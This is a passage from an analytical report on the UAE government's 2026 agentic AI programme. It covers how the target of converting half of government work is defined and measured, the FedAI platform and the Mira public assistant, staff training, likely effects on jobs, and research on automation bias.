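The next day, the council discussed the results of the project's first phase. According to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), this phase consisted of building skills, surveying government work and setting priorities. Ministries and other entities had submitted projects, which they would launch "in the coming phase". TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project* also places the use of agentic AI in the second phase.

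The 90-day round therefore seems to have produced proposals and plans, not working services. This assumes the round was part of the first phase, which the official account doesn't state, although the dates and the work match. Some entities may have launched a service early, but the council's published summary doesn't mention any.

The government had another chance to report results at its annual meetings in November. Sheikh Mohammed had said beforehand that the meetings would cover entities' progress with AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Sheikh Mansour's council met there and reviewed updates on government programmes, the Arabic-language newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported. Al Gergawi promised faster results, according to The National's *UAE will move forward 20 years* (2026). As of early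 December, there appears to be no public list of the services the 50 entities chose, count of those in use or data on how well they work.

### Higher goals and a third track

Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reported that, later in June, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each promised to convert 75 per cent of their operations, services and specialised functions within two years. They lead and oversee the plan, so their goals set an example for the rest of the government. The ministry also monitors other entities' progress, so it benefits from a loose definition of "converted".

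The ministry's own plan has four stages: assessing readiness, building skills, running pilots and fully launching agents. The ministry also created an award for the three AI agents with the best measurable impact, and the Presidential Court planned a similar one. An award for impact is a better incentive than one for speed, as long as someone measures the work before the agent is introduced.

A third track began on 9 August, when more than 100 officials attended a workshop on using agentic AI for planning and policy. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026), it covers seven areas:

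- strategy and projects
- foresight and strategic intelligence
- policies
- structures and governance
- government performance
- global competitiveness
- innovation in government

Participants discussed a timetable and ways to identify and classify "strategic tasks", according to Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*. They also adopted the principle that humans lead and agentic AI enables.

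Strategic tasks are harder to count than services. A licensing office can count renewals, but a ministry may write only one energy policy in five years. If an agent gathers the research and staff do everything else, it is unclear whether the ministry has converted all, part or none of the task.

The Cabinet's own AI system is similarly hard to count. At the meeting that set the agenda for November, ministers approved a system of 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse proposed policies and laws, estimate their effects and make recommendations. Judging by Dubai Media Office's description, this is assistive use. The government could count the advisors as 32 conversions or as one, or leave them out because they don't replace an existing operation.

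On 25 November, seven months after Sheikh Mohammed announced the target, the Cabinet approved a strategy for reaching it. Gulf News lists these goals:

- move 50 per cent of government operations, services and procedures to models "supported by Agentic AI"
- train 80,000 federal employees
- keep at least 90 per cent of agentic AI models and systems within secure government infrastructure
- cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50 per cent
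- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent

### What the 50 per cent refers to

Officials and news reports have described the target in several ways since April:

| Date in 2026 | Half of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Sectors and services; also sectors, services and operations | Dubai Media Office |
| 12 May | Sectors and services; also processes and services | Dubai Media Office |
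| 18 May | Services and operations ("at least" half) | Dubai Media Office |
| June | Operations, procedures and services | TradeArabia |
| August | Operations, services and tasks | Aletihad |
| 14 October | Federal services | Emarat Al Youm |
| 25 November | Operations, services and procedures | Gulf News |
| 27 November | Sectors, services and processes | Gokulan |

Some of the differences come from translation, since Al Bayan uses an Arabic word that can mean either "operations" or "processes". But translation doesn't explain why only some versions include "sectors", or why Al Olama's October version covers only services.

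The target's wording affects how many public services an entity must convert. Suppose an entity has 20 public services and 80 internal operations. If the target applies to the combined total, the entity could meet it by converting 50 operations and no public services. If the target applies to each group separately, the entity must convert 10 services and 40 operations.

Merging services can also change the result. The first services to convert include "bundles", which combine related services. Suppose an entity has ten services, merges five into one bundle and converts the bundle. It could report one conversion out of six, or 17 per cent. It could also count the original services and report five out of ten, which would meet the target.

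### How half the services can be a small part of the work

Some services have far more users than others. In an invented example, a government has 100 services that handle 900,000 transactions a year. Ten large services handle 72,000 each, or 80 per cent of the total, and the other 90 are small and handle 2,000 each. A transaction takes staff one minute in a large service, because software already does most of the work, and 30 minutes in a small one.

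| Services converted | Share of services | Share of transactions | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 small | 50% | 11% | 49% |
| 5 large and 45 small | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 large and 40 small | 50% | 89% | 51% |
| 7 large | 7% | 56% | 8% |

The first three rows meet a target of half the services, but their share of transactions ranges from 11 to 89 per cent. The last row meets a target of half the transactions with only seven services. Using agents for those seven would affect many people but save staff little time, even if the agents did all the work.

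Counting only transactions would therefore also be a poor measure. A government would start with the large services to help the most users, but might start with the small ones to free up staff. Publishing all three shares would show which approach it had taken.

UAE federal entities had 1,633 digital services in 2025 and completed more than 308 million digital transactions, an average of about 189,000 per service, according to Dubai Media Office figures. Half of the services would be about 817, but the official account does not break down transactions by service, so it's impossible to tell how much work those 817 would represent. The figures also leave out internal operations, which have no obvious equivalent of a transaction.

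### What counts as converted

The official description of a converted service has loosened. On 12 May, Dubai Media Office described it as a model capable of "executing tasks and making decisions independently". The November strategy requires only that agentic AI "support" the model.

If an agent checks applications to renew a professional licence and drafts decisions for an employee to approve, the service probably wouldn't count under the May description, because the agent doesn't decide, but it probably would under the November wording. If the customer happiness agent helped call centre staff answer questions about 200 services, an entity might even claim that agentic AI supported all 200.

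A definition also has to cover partial use. An agent might handle 30 of every 100 applications and pass the difficult ones to staff. If the whole service counts as converted, the total will overstate how much work the agent does. The same problem arises if an entity counts a service on launch day and later switches the agent off because of errors.

The government could avoid most of these problems by reporting how many cases an agent handled in each service and how many of those an employee approved. Readers could then apply their own definition.

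### When the two years end

Sheikh Mohammed set a "defined timeline" of two years on 23 April 2026, so the deadline should be 23 April 2028. But on 14 October, Emarat Al Youm reported that Al Olama expected AI agents to deliver half of federal services within "the coming two years", which, taken literally, would move the deadline to October 2028. Sheikh Hamdan also said "within two years" in the announcement that Gokulan reported on 27 November, and that would move it to November 2028.

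Both men were probably repeating the plan's usual phrase, since officials do not appear to have announced an extension. Stating a calendar date would prevent the confusion. If the original deadline stands, seven of the 24 months had passed when the Cabinet approved the strategy.

### The goals for time and quality

A goal to cut time by 50 per cent needs a baseline measurement of how long the work took before the change, but the official account of the strategy gives none. It also doesn't specify whether the target applies to the time an employee spends on a case or the time the applicant waits. If an application needs one hour of work but spends ten days waiting for another department, an agent could halve the work and save the applicant only 30 minutes.

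The baseline year also matters. By February 2024, the Ministry of Finance had already reported cutting the time for a catalogue purchase from 60 days to six minutes. If the government compares new figures with those from before the purchasing platform, catalogue purchasing would easily meet the target without the new agents.

An average can also overstate the time saved. Suppose one operation falls from 10 hours to one, a cut of 90 per cent, and another from 100 hours to 90, a cut of 10 per cent. The average cut is 50 per cent, but total time falls by only 17 per cent, from 110 hours to 91.

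The goal of 90 per cent better quality and accuracy is even less clear. Suppose an entity makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 95 per cent of them right, leaving 500 mistakes. The goal could have at least three meanings:

- Cutting mistakes by 90 per cent would leave 50, which would be an excellent result.
- Reaching an accuracy of 90 per cent would mean 1,000 mistakes, twice as many as before.
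- Raising the accuracy rate itself by 90 per cent is impossible, because the result would be above 100 per cent.

The first meaning is the most plausible, but the entity would still need to know how many mistakes it makes now. "Quality" is harder to measure and could mean anything from clear writing to customer satisfaction. The government would need to choose a measure before it introduced an agent, because afterwards it could pick whichever one had improved most.

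If entities use 100 agentic AI systems, they could still meet the 90 per cent security goal with ten of them running outside secure government infrastructure. One of those ten might handle more cases, or more sensitive data, than all the others together.

### How rewarding speed can affect the results

Suppose two entities each build ten agents, and four in each set make serious mistakes. The first entity launches all ten in March. The second spends three more months testing, finds the four bad agents and launches the other six in June. The first would look better on speed and the number of services converted, even though the second did the better job.

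Ministers under pressure to move quickly could also rename existing software. The operations track began partly with a survey of AI applications that entities already had or were developing. The survey is a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it also produces a list of systems that entities could report as conversions. Al Gergawi's ministry alone had about 140 AI assistants by 20 May. If the count includes systems from before 23 April, some of the reported progress will predate the plan.

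Problems may also be reported late. An entity that switches off a faulty agent lowers its own total, so its managers have a reason to leave the agent running or describe the fault as minor. There is no public evidence that federal entities have done any of this, but outsiders would find it hard to notice because entities choose their own indicators and have published no common definition.

The government could reduce these incentives while keeping the deadline. It could count only conversions since April 2026 that are still in use after six months, and have someone outside the entity check a sample of cases. It could also give managers credit for withdrawing an agent that failed.

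### The government's case for a deadline

Sheikh Mohammed argues that the government should move quickly because technology is advancing ever faster and people need a faster, more responsive government. Before the November meetings, he told government teams that "we do not wait for the perfect conditions to continue delivering". He was talking about the country's work in general, but he then asked every team to take part in the agentic AI project.

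A deadline has practical advantages too. Many services need data from more than one entity, and a ministry has little reason to prepare its records for another entity's agent if that entity might not build one for years. A shared date gives both a reason to start. It also makes it harder for an entity to keep running small pilots without changing how it works. The public can hold a government to a date more easily than to a promise to adopt AI when it is ready.

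The last advantage depends on a credible count. If people outside the government can't tell what "half" means, they won't know whether it met the target by the deadline.

The April plan requires assessments before any wider rollout, which could prevent a rushed one, but officials have not said what results would stop a rollout. If the tax auditing agent were still making too many mistakes in early 2028, the FTA would have to choose between meeting the deadline and doing more testing.

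## The shared platform and the public assistant

A federal entity can build an AI agent largely by itself, but it usually can't supply everything the agent needs to finish a job. The government has tried to provide the rest centrally, through two data policies in April 2026 and a shared platform called FedAI in November. It also plans to open Mira, an AI assistant for the public, in March 2027.

### What an agent needs from the rest of government

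Suppose a resident wants to renew a residence permit. One ministry has the employment contract, another has the result of a medical test, and an immigration authority has the old permit. An agent at the authority can handle the renewal only if it has:

- records it can rely on
- permission to read data that other entities hold
- a way to check who is asking
- a controlled place to run, where administrators can see what it does and switch it off

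If two databases name different employers for a resident, an experienced employee may know that one is slow to update, but an agent may use the first record it finds. Permission to read records should also be narrow. The authority needs to know that the resident passed the medical test, but it doesn't need the rest of the medical file.

An ordinary online form avoids some of these problems because the resident uploads the contract and an employee checks it. An agent meant to save people the upload has to find the right contract itself.

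### Collecting data once

On 23 April, the day Sheikh Mohammed announced the 50 per cent target, the Cabinet approved policies on digital records and data sharing. The records policy makes digital records the official source of core data for government services, according to Dubai Media Office. It also provides for a guide to the records and continuous work on their quality.

The data sharing policy requires entities to collect data once and use it securely across government. In the example, the authority would get the contract from the ministry instead of asking the resident for another copy. The policy also covers the emirates' own governments and the private sector, so it applies more widely than the 50 per cent target.

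Collecting data once saves people time, but it can spread mistakes. If a clerk enters the wrong date of birth, every entity that uses the record will repeat the error. Correcting the original fixes it everywhere only if the other entities read that record instead of keeping their own copies. Asking for the same document several times is tedious, but it gives several employees a chance to notice a mistake.

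Officials said the policy would set clear governance rules and safeguard privacy, but the official account doesn't say which entities may see which records or whether people can find out who has used their data. Some data, such as tax information, has separate protection.

The Cabinet approved a guide that encourages entities to reuse existing digital identities and wallets for identity checks. Many services already use UAE Pass, so an entity has little reason to build its own login for an agent.

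### What entities can do on FedAI

The Cabinet approved the launch of FedAI on 25 November. Federal entities can use it to develop, run and share AI agents. If one ministry builds an agent that sorts complaints by subject, another could adapt it instead of paying for a new one. Officials expect this to cut costs and speed up projects. But if the original agent misreads complaints written in Urdu, every ministry that adapts it may have the same problem.

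Entities enter the platform through its National AI Gateway, which Gulf News describes as "a single secure point of access". Al Bayan reports that entities can use the gateway to look up approved suppliers, available products, examples of how to use them and the requirements for connecting them to existing systems. The government is also to make sure that the approved platforms work together.

The National AI Gateway sounds like a catalogue. In the software industry, an "AI gateway" is usually a checkpoint that handles every request an agent sends to an AI model, and it can check permissions, block sensitive data and keep a log. The National AI Gateway may do this too, but officials haven't said so. A catalogue shows only what entities could use, while a checkpoint could also record how often they used it, which would help the government measure its progress towards the 50 per cent target.

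Officials also want FedAI to replace the unregulated use of online AI tools. An employee who pastes a complaint into a free chatbot may be sending someone's passport number to a company that has no contract with the government. Banning such tools is unlikely to work if staff have no equally convenient alternative, so providing an approved one is sensible.

Under its strategy, the government aims to keep at least 90 per cent of agentic AI models and systems within "secure government infrastructure". The official account doesn't define this phrase, which could cover a foreign company's data centre in the UAE or only machines the government controls. It is also unclear how the government would count an agent that runs on a ministry's server but sends each question, including any personal data in it, to a model abroad.

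### The 17 partners

On 27 November the government announced the first 17 companies to join FedAI. Sheikh Hamdan said they would give entities "secure, flexible access" to AI models, platforms and other products, according to TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan witnesses 17 partners joining UAE Agentic AI ecosystem*. Al Bayan had already printed the full list when CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) reported on 29 November that it was still unpublished. The table groups the companies by their main business because the announcement doesn't specify what each will supply.

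| Type of company | Partners |
|---|---|
| G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and related companies | G42, Core42, Inception42, Presight |
| UAE telecoms and data centre companies | Etisalat, du, Moro Hub |
| Other UAE AI companies | Arabic.AI, Open Innovation, SAAL |
| American cloud and software companies | AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Canadian developer of AI models | Cohere |
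| Not clear from the announcement | EDC |

Arabic.AI has described its role only in general terms. In a press release reproduced in Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026), the company says it will contribute Arabic-language and "sovereign" AI. Good Arabic matters for federal AI agents because they have to work with Arabic laws and records.

The 17 are separate from the nine companies that will help train federal staff. Ata (2026) describes those nine in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

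The announcement gives no contract values and doesn't explain how the government chose the partners. If entities can buy only from the gateway's approved suppliers, getting onto the list could matter as much to a company as winning a tender. Al Bayan reports that the platform is open to new models, which could reduce lock-in if an entity can move an agent to another company's model without rebuilding most of it.

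### What "sovereign" can mean

Officials call FedAI "sovereign", which broadly means that the UAE controls its own data and systems. Six of the 17 partners are foreign, so how much control the UAE has depends on how the government uses their products. The table compares three possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the data goes | What the supplier still controls |
|---|---|---|
| An open model on government machines | It can stay with the government | Whether to release new versions |
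| A foreign company's model in a UAE data centre | It can stay in the country | Updates, the licence and perhaps daily operation |
| A foreign company's model abroad | It leaves the country | Almost everything, within the contract |

Al Bayan reports that FedAI will host open models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Once the government has downloaded a model's files, the developer can't see the government's questions or switch the model off. The government would still need imported chips to run the models, and would have to find and fix many of their faults itself.

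Keeping data in the UAE doesn't always keep it under UAE control. Under a 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, US authorities can require American providers to hand over data they control, including data stored abroad. The UAE government could reduce this risk by encrypting the data and keeping the keys. But a model normally has to work on readable text, so encrypting stored files doesn't remove the risk completely.

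Control also includes the ability to keep a service running. If a supplier withdrew after a dispute or because its own government restricted exports, an entity with an open model could carry on, while one that rented a model might have to stop. A foreign model may be suitable for summarising published laws but a poor choice for medical records. Officials haven't said which arrangement FedAI will use for which kinds of data.

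### Zero trust and the other security policies

At the meeting where it approved FedAI, the Cabinet also approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy, a National Cybersecurity Index and a National Cyber Crisis Management Framework. Gulf News names all three but does not describe their contents.

A zero-trust network trusts no user or system by default, so it checks each request, even one from inside the government. On older networks, anyone who logs in may be able to reach many systems, so an attacker with one stolen password can do a lot of damage.

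In the residence permit example, the authority's agent requests a medical result from a ministry. The ministry's system would check which agent was making the request, which resident it was acting for and whether that resident had applied for a renewal. If an attacker tricked the agent into requesting a thousand medical results, the system could refuse any without a matching application. These checks couldn't stop the agent from misreading a result it was allowed to see.

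These checks require each agent to have its own identity. If an agent uses an employee's login, the ministry can't tell whether the agent or the employee opened a file, and the agent can access everything the employee can.

A crisis plan will matter more as entities move onto FedAI. When one ministry's computers fail, the others can usually keep working, but a fault in a shared platform could interrupt many services at once. Officials haven't said whether each service must keep a way for staff to do the work without FedAI.

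### Whether the May agents run on FedAI

The four agents that launched on 20 May almost certainly came before FedAI. On 9 September, Al Bayan reported that the strategy's projects included creating FedAI, which suggests that it was still under development nearly four months after the agents appeared. Its account of a ministerial council meeting on 1 July doesn't mention FedAI, although a short summary could easily have left it out.

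The platform was working in some form before the Cabinet approved its launch. On 13 October, the council discussed the results of connecting ministries and other federal entities to it, according to Al Bayan. Officials don't appear to have said whether the government has moved the four agents to FedAI, or where the agents ran in May. Al Gergawi's ministry had its GovAI platform by then, but there is no public evidence that GovAI hosted any of the four.

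### What Mira is meant to do

Sheikh Mohammed presented Mira on 23 November to about 1,000 federal officials. He described a personal assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor, with one interface for all government services. Al Bayan quotes his examples of people who could use it:

- a parent asking how a child is doing at a government school
- a patient keeping track of appointments and talking to a doctor by phone
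- an investor renewing contracts
- a pensioner asking about a pension
- a citizen renewing a passport or identity card

Some of these requests only need information, while others involve a transaction. Mira has to check who is asking and find the right record to answer the pensioner, but to renew a passport it also has to submit an application and follow it through. Sheikh Mohammed said Mira would carry out transactions as well as answer questions, so its official description is much closer to autonomous use than those of the four May agents.

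Another difference is that Mira will deal directly with the public, while the May agents mostly help staff. Staff can correct a wrong answer before passing it on, but members of the public may have no way of knowing that it is wrong. A pensioner given the wrong figure, for example, might plan a year's spending around it.

People will be able to use Mira in their own language, which could help the UAE's many foreign residents. But officials haven't listed the languages, and AI models are usually better at some than others. The government would need to test Mira separately in each one, since it could do well in Arabic and English and still explain a visa rule incorrectly in Malayalam.

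### One request, from question to passport

Officials have described how Mira will handle a request only in outline. The fullest account comes from Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister of Cabinet Affairs, as reported by Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. Combined with Sheikh Mohammed's description, it suggests that a passport renewal would go roughly like this:

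1. A citizen opens Mira on a phone and asks for a new passport in everyday language.
2. Mira identifies the citizen. Sheikh Mohammed said that it would know the user, but not how. UAE Pass could do this.
3. Mira works out which entity handles the request and what that entity requires.
4. It gets the relevant information from the entities that hold it and prepares the documents.
5. It co-ordinates with the entity responsible for passports, which processes the renewal.
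6. The citizen receives the passport. Mira can supply official documents, but someone still has to print and deliver a passport.

The account doesn't say whether the citizen sees the application before Mira submits it. If a father asks Mira to "renew our passports", he might mean his and his wife's, or the whole family's. A confirmation screen listing each name and fee would let him correct a wrong guess before paying.

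Officials also haven't said whether an employee would approve the renewal. If Mira only collected the documents and an official checked the application, the public would get a simpler service, but officials would make the decision much as they do now. If software also approved the renewal, the government would need a way to catch false identities and unusual cases.

A rejected application could be harder to deal with. The entity might have an old photograph, or a name that doesn't match the identity card. Bin Taliah said people would no longer need to remember which entity provides a service. But when something goes wrong, they will need to know which entity made the decision, or have Mira send the complaint to the right place.

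### From March to the end of 2027

Mira will open in March 2027 with priority services, including residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. It is meant to offer all UAE government services by the end of the year. The federal government had 1,633 digital services in 2025. Connecting all of them between March and December would mean adding an average of more than 160 a month, unless the government first merged or closed some.

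On 25 November, Sheikh Mohammed said that the Cabinet had told all federal entities to connect their services to Mira by deadlines it had approved. Gulf News doesn't give the deadlines. The Cabinet also ordered the creation of executive teams to speed up the work. According to CairoScene, FedAI is expected to support Mira, although the official account of the meeting doesn't describe how the two are related.

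Connecting a service to Mira doesn't necessarily change the work behind it, but the November strategy is worded loosely enough that an entity could argue that every service available through Mira counts as converted under the 50 per cent target. If the government accepted that argument and connected every service on time, it would pass the target for public services almost four months before April 2028, even if staff still handled every application as before.

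## Training 80,000 employees and the effect on jobs

On 18 May 2026, two days before the government launched the four agents, the Cabinet approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI. Sheikh Mohammed called it the largest training programme in the UAE government's history. According to Aletihad, Al Gergawi said the whole federal workforce numbers 80,000, so the programme has to include receptionists and inspectors as well as programmers.

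### Who will learn what

The programme covers everyone from ministers to new recruits, in five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and employees who will train others. In its official account, Dubai Media Office doesn't say how many people are in each category or what they will learn. The 80,000 could therefore include both programmers who learn to build agents and clerks who learn to type requests.

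Officials have also described the goal in different ways. Al Gergawi said the programme would turn federal employees into "experts", and Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026) repeats that aim. FAHR, the federal human resources authority, also wrote of "experts" in May, but in September it said the goal was to give employees the knowledge and skills to use agentic AI effectively, which is more realistic for an entire workforce.

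A digital learning platform powered by AI agents is meant to give each employee a course suited to their job and current skills. On 27 November, more than six months after the Cabinet approved the programme, Ata said the government was still developing the platform.

In May, FAHR signed an agreement with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence to support the training. Nine technology companies joined on 27 November: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, AI71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. They will provide courses, labs and workshops. Neither Ata nor Al Bayan reports the cost or how many employees each company will teach.

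All of them except AI71 and Accenture are also FedAI partners. Employees will benefit from practising on tools they may later use at work. But a company has little reason to teach them when a rival's product would be better, or when they don't need AI at all.

It is also unclear whether foreign employees will get the same training. The May decision covered all federal staff, but Ata describes the nine partnerships as developing expertise among Emirati employees.

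### Progress so far

As of early December 2026, officials do not appear to have published a count of employees who have finished the training. The most concrete figure is in FAHR's *Launch of the First Cohort of the Train-the-Trainer Programme for Agentic AI* (2026), which reports that 250 employees from 50 federal entities joined the first course for trainers in September. They make up about 0.3 per cent of the 80,000.

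The course takes 60 hours over three months. It covers designing and governing agents, finding uses for them, teaching skills and managing change. Participants also do projects in their own entities. FAHR plans to train four groups of 250 Emiratis. If the groups run one after another, the last will finish around September 2027, about seven months before the deadline for the 50 per cent target.

The 1,000 trainers would then have 79,000 colleagues to teach, or 79 each, which makes four classes of about 20. A one-day course would be easy to fit in, but teaching the full 60 hours to all four classes would take each trainer 240 hours, or six weeks full-time. FAHR hasn't said how long the course for ordinary employees will be. The trainers could start before September 2027, and the companies and the learning platform could take on some of the work.

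Other training figures are attendance counts. In June, 600 employees of the Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs took part in a workshop on agentic AI, according to Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026). The report doesn't describe any skills they gained.

The government has published no test scores and no evidence that training has changed anyone's work. It plans to link training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews, so government entities will need to record who has completed it. If attendance counts as completion, ambitious employees will attend whether or not they learn anything. A good test result wouldn't show that an employee's work had changed either, because the employee might return to an office with no AI agent to use.

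*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, suggests that training might do the most good among frontline staff, who used generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but knew less about the rules for it. The researchers recommend giving guidance through supervisors and in the tools themselves, since a published policy may not reach the people who need it.

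### ADNOC's agents

At the retreat on 20 May, officials presented the state oil company, ADNOC, as an example of rapid adoption. Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the company and is also industry minister, said it had more than 115 AI agents in corporate functions such as human resources, finance, procurement and auditing. It had also trained 20,000 employees to build AI models for their own jobs. According to Dubai Media Office, 3,000 of these models were active and use of agentic AI had reached 80 per cent over the previous 90 days.

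There was therefore about one active model for every seven trained employees. Some models may serve whole teams, so the other six employees may have benefited too. Letting staff build their own tools is useful because a payroll clerk, for example, knows which parts of payroll waste the most time. But when a payroll rule changes, someone has to find every model that uses the old rule, including those whose builders have left.

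The official account doesn't define the 80 per cent utilisation figure. It could be the share of employees who used an agent or the share of agents that someone used. Suppose it means employees, and 800 of the 1,000 with access use an agent. Utilisation is then 80 per cent whether they use it once in 90 days or every morning.

On that reading, the figure would show that most staff had at least tried the tools, but not that the tools had helped. An employee who asks an agent to draft a contract, finds the draft useless and writes a new one would still count as a user. To measure results, ADNOC would have to compare the time, cost and mistakes for the same work with and without agents, and the official account includes no such comparison.

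ADNOC's experience is most relevant to the government's internal operations, especially procurement. Its auditing agents presumably examine the company's own records, which is very different from auditing taxpayers. If an agent wrongly flags an expense claim, a manager can sort it out with a colleague, whereas a business has a much harder time getting a mistaken tax bill withdrawn.

A licensing authority also has to decide every application, however unusual, and applicants can't go to a competitor instead. A company has more freedom to use agents only for the work they do well. Al Jaber attributed ADNOC's success to strong leadership, organisational readiness and speed of execution. Those may help a ministry introduce agents, but it would still need to work out how to explain a refused licence.

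### Jobs and a tenfold rise in output

Officials say the plan will change federal jobs without replacing the people in them. "Agentic AI does not replace people, it makes them more capable," Al Gergawi said in June. At the retreat he had said it would give people more time for their families, creative work and new businesses. Ohood Al Roumi, who leads the training and chairs FAHR, expects employees and agents to work as one team. None of these statements guarantees that the number of jobs will stay the same.

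Al Gergawi wants the 80,000 trained employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000. If the amount of work stayed the same, the government would need only 8,000 people to do it. To keep all 80,000 busy, it would have to find far more work or shorten their hours. The FTA could check many more tax returns, but demand for services such as passports won't grow tenfold.

The target is also much higher than the evidence he offered supports. He cited global studies that found productivity gains of more than 40 per cent in some sectors. A 40 per cent gain would give the federal workforce the capacity of 112,000 people.

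Even if agents took over half of all staff time, output would only double. If *s* is the share of staff time that agents take over, and the remaining work takes as long as before, each employee can handle 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as many cases:

| Share of staff time agents take over | Output per employee | Equivalent workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.4 times | 112,000 |
| 50% | 2 times | 160,000 |
| 75% | 4 times | 320,000 |
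| 90% | 10 times | 800,000 |

These figures assume that nobody spends time supervising the agents. If agents took over half the work but checking them took a tenth of all staff time, output would rise by 67 per cent instead of doubling. Agents could also do work that staff never had time for, such as reading every invoice instead of a sample. Counting this extra work as output might bring the government closer to its target, but it wouldn't free any staff time.

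### What outside experts expected

Experts who spoke to The National soon after the launch disagreed about how far the change would go. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, predicted that within a year or two an agent could do any task a person does with a keyboard and mouse. He said a group of agents might prepare a minister's policy brief in 20 minutes instead of a day, though people would still have a role.

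Nikhil D'Souza, general manager of the Dubai human resources company Nathan & Nathan, expected employers to redesign jobs more than eliminate them, with employees increasingly supervising AI systems and checking their work. He therefore advised organisations to retrain their staff, advice he has a commercial interest in giving.

The two predictions are compatible, because an employer may not let an agent do a task even if it can. A procurement officer might stop comparing prices by hand but still have to approve the purchase, since federal rules require an employee's approval. Raymond Khoury, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, said that to keep the public's confidence, governments would need to leave some tasks mainly to people.

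Private employers have already linked job cuts to AI. The National cited Amazon, which was cutting 14,000 corporate jobs, and the bank Standard Chartered, which was cutting 7,000. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and neither example shows what the UAE government will do.

There appears to be no public evidence so far that the plan has led federal entities to cut, move or create posts. The 1,000 trainers are existing federal staff with new duties, so they don't count as new jobs. Job losses could also be hard to spot, because an entity can shrink by not replacing people who leave, or by ending a contract with an outside call centre whose workers were never federal employees. The government could make these changes visible by publishing each entity's numbers of staff, vacancies and contractors before and after it introduces an agent.

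### Noticing a plausible mistake

According to their official descriptions, the four May agents mostly help staff, so their safety depends heavily on employees noticing when a plausible answer is wrong, which is harder than spotting nonsense. An auditor can check a report that an invoice has no supplier tax number by looking for the number, but a report that 400 invoices are all in order gives the auditor nothing in particular to check.

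Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't ensure that people catch them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, in which 70 per cent thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't test whether people caught the mistakes.

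*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that did test this, with 44 doctors in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary medical sources. The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group received the original advice for all six patients, while the other received advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the patients. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

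| Result | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The first difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8.3 to 19.7 points. It may also understate the effect of a wrong answer, because half the advice in the second group was still sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points, even though using the advice was optional. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

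The trial was small and had no comparison group of doctors without the training, so the training may have helped without solving the problem. Medical diagnosis is also different from checking a tax record. But the doctors were experts working in their own field, and they had just over 12 minutes per patient, while a call at the Ministry of Finance lasts less than five.

The trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because they all had access to it. A larger study, *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by Shaw and Nave, included people working without AI. The researchers gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and secretly controlled whether a chatbot answered correctly. According to PsyPost, people got about 46 per cent right without the chatbot, 71 per cent with correct advice from it and about 31 per cent with wrong advice. In the first experiment, those who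 consulted the chatbot followed about 80 per cent of its wrong answers.

If those effects stayed the same, a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time would raise average accuracy by 21 points, even with the uncritical copying. Relying on AI can therefore be sensible for people who find the task difficult. It makes less sense for an auditor who is already right 95 per cent of the time without it, because copying the chatbot would double their mistakes.

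Training could improve these results. Participants overruled far more wrong answers when they were rewarded for accuracy and learned immediately whether each answer was right, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). FAHR could add immediate feedback to training exercises with planted errors.

The test would need to count both the wrong drafts that employees approve and the correct drafts they reject. Suppose an employee checks 100 drafts, ten of which are wrong, and catches eight of those ten. That is a good result if the employee also rejects two correct drafts, but a poor one if the employee rejects 40, because staff would then spend much of their time redoing good work. FAHR could repeat the test a few months later to see whether employees had become less careful.

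The productivity target could undo some of the benefit. If the government expected ten times as many cases in the same working day, an employee who now spends 30 minutes on a case would have three minutes, including time for the check.

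## Errors, oversight and redress

Suppose an immigration authority's agent refuses to renew a residence permit because a ministry's database still lists the applicant's old employer. The authority issued the refusal, the ministry kept the wrong record and a company supplied the AI model. Each could tell the applicant to complain to another. *Human-centric AI* (2026), an article on the UAE's plan in the Indian magazine *The Week*, names this as a risk of agents that act across several systems.

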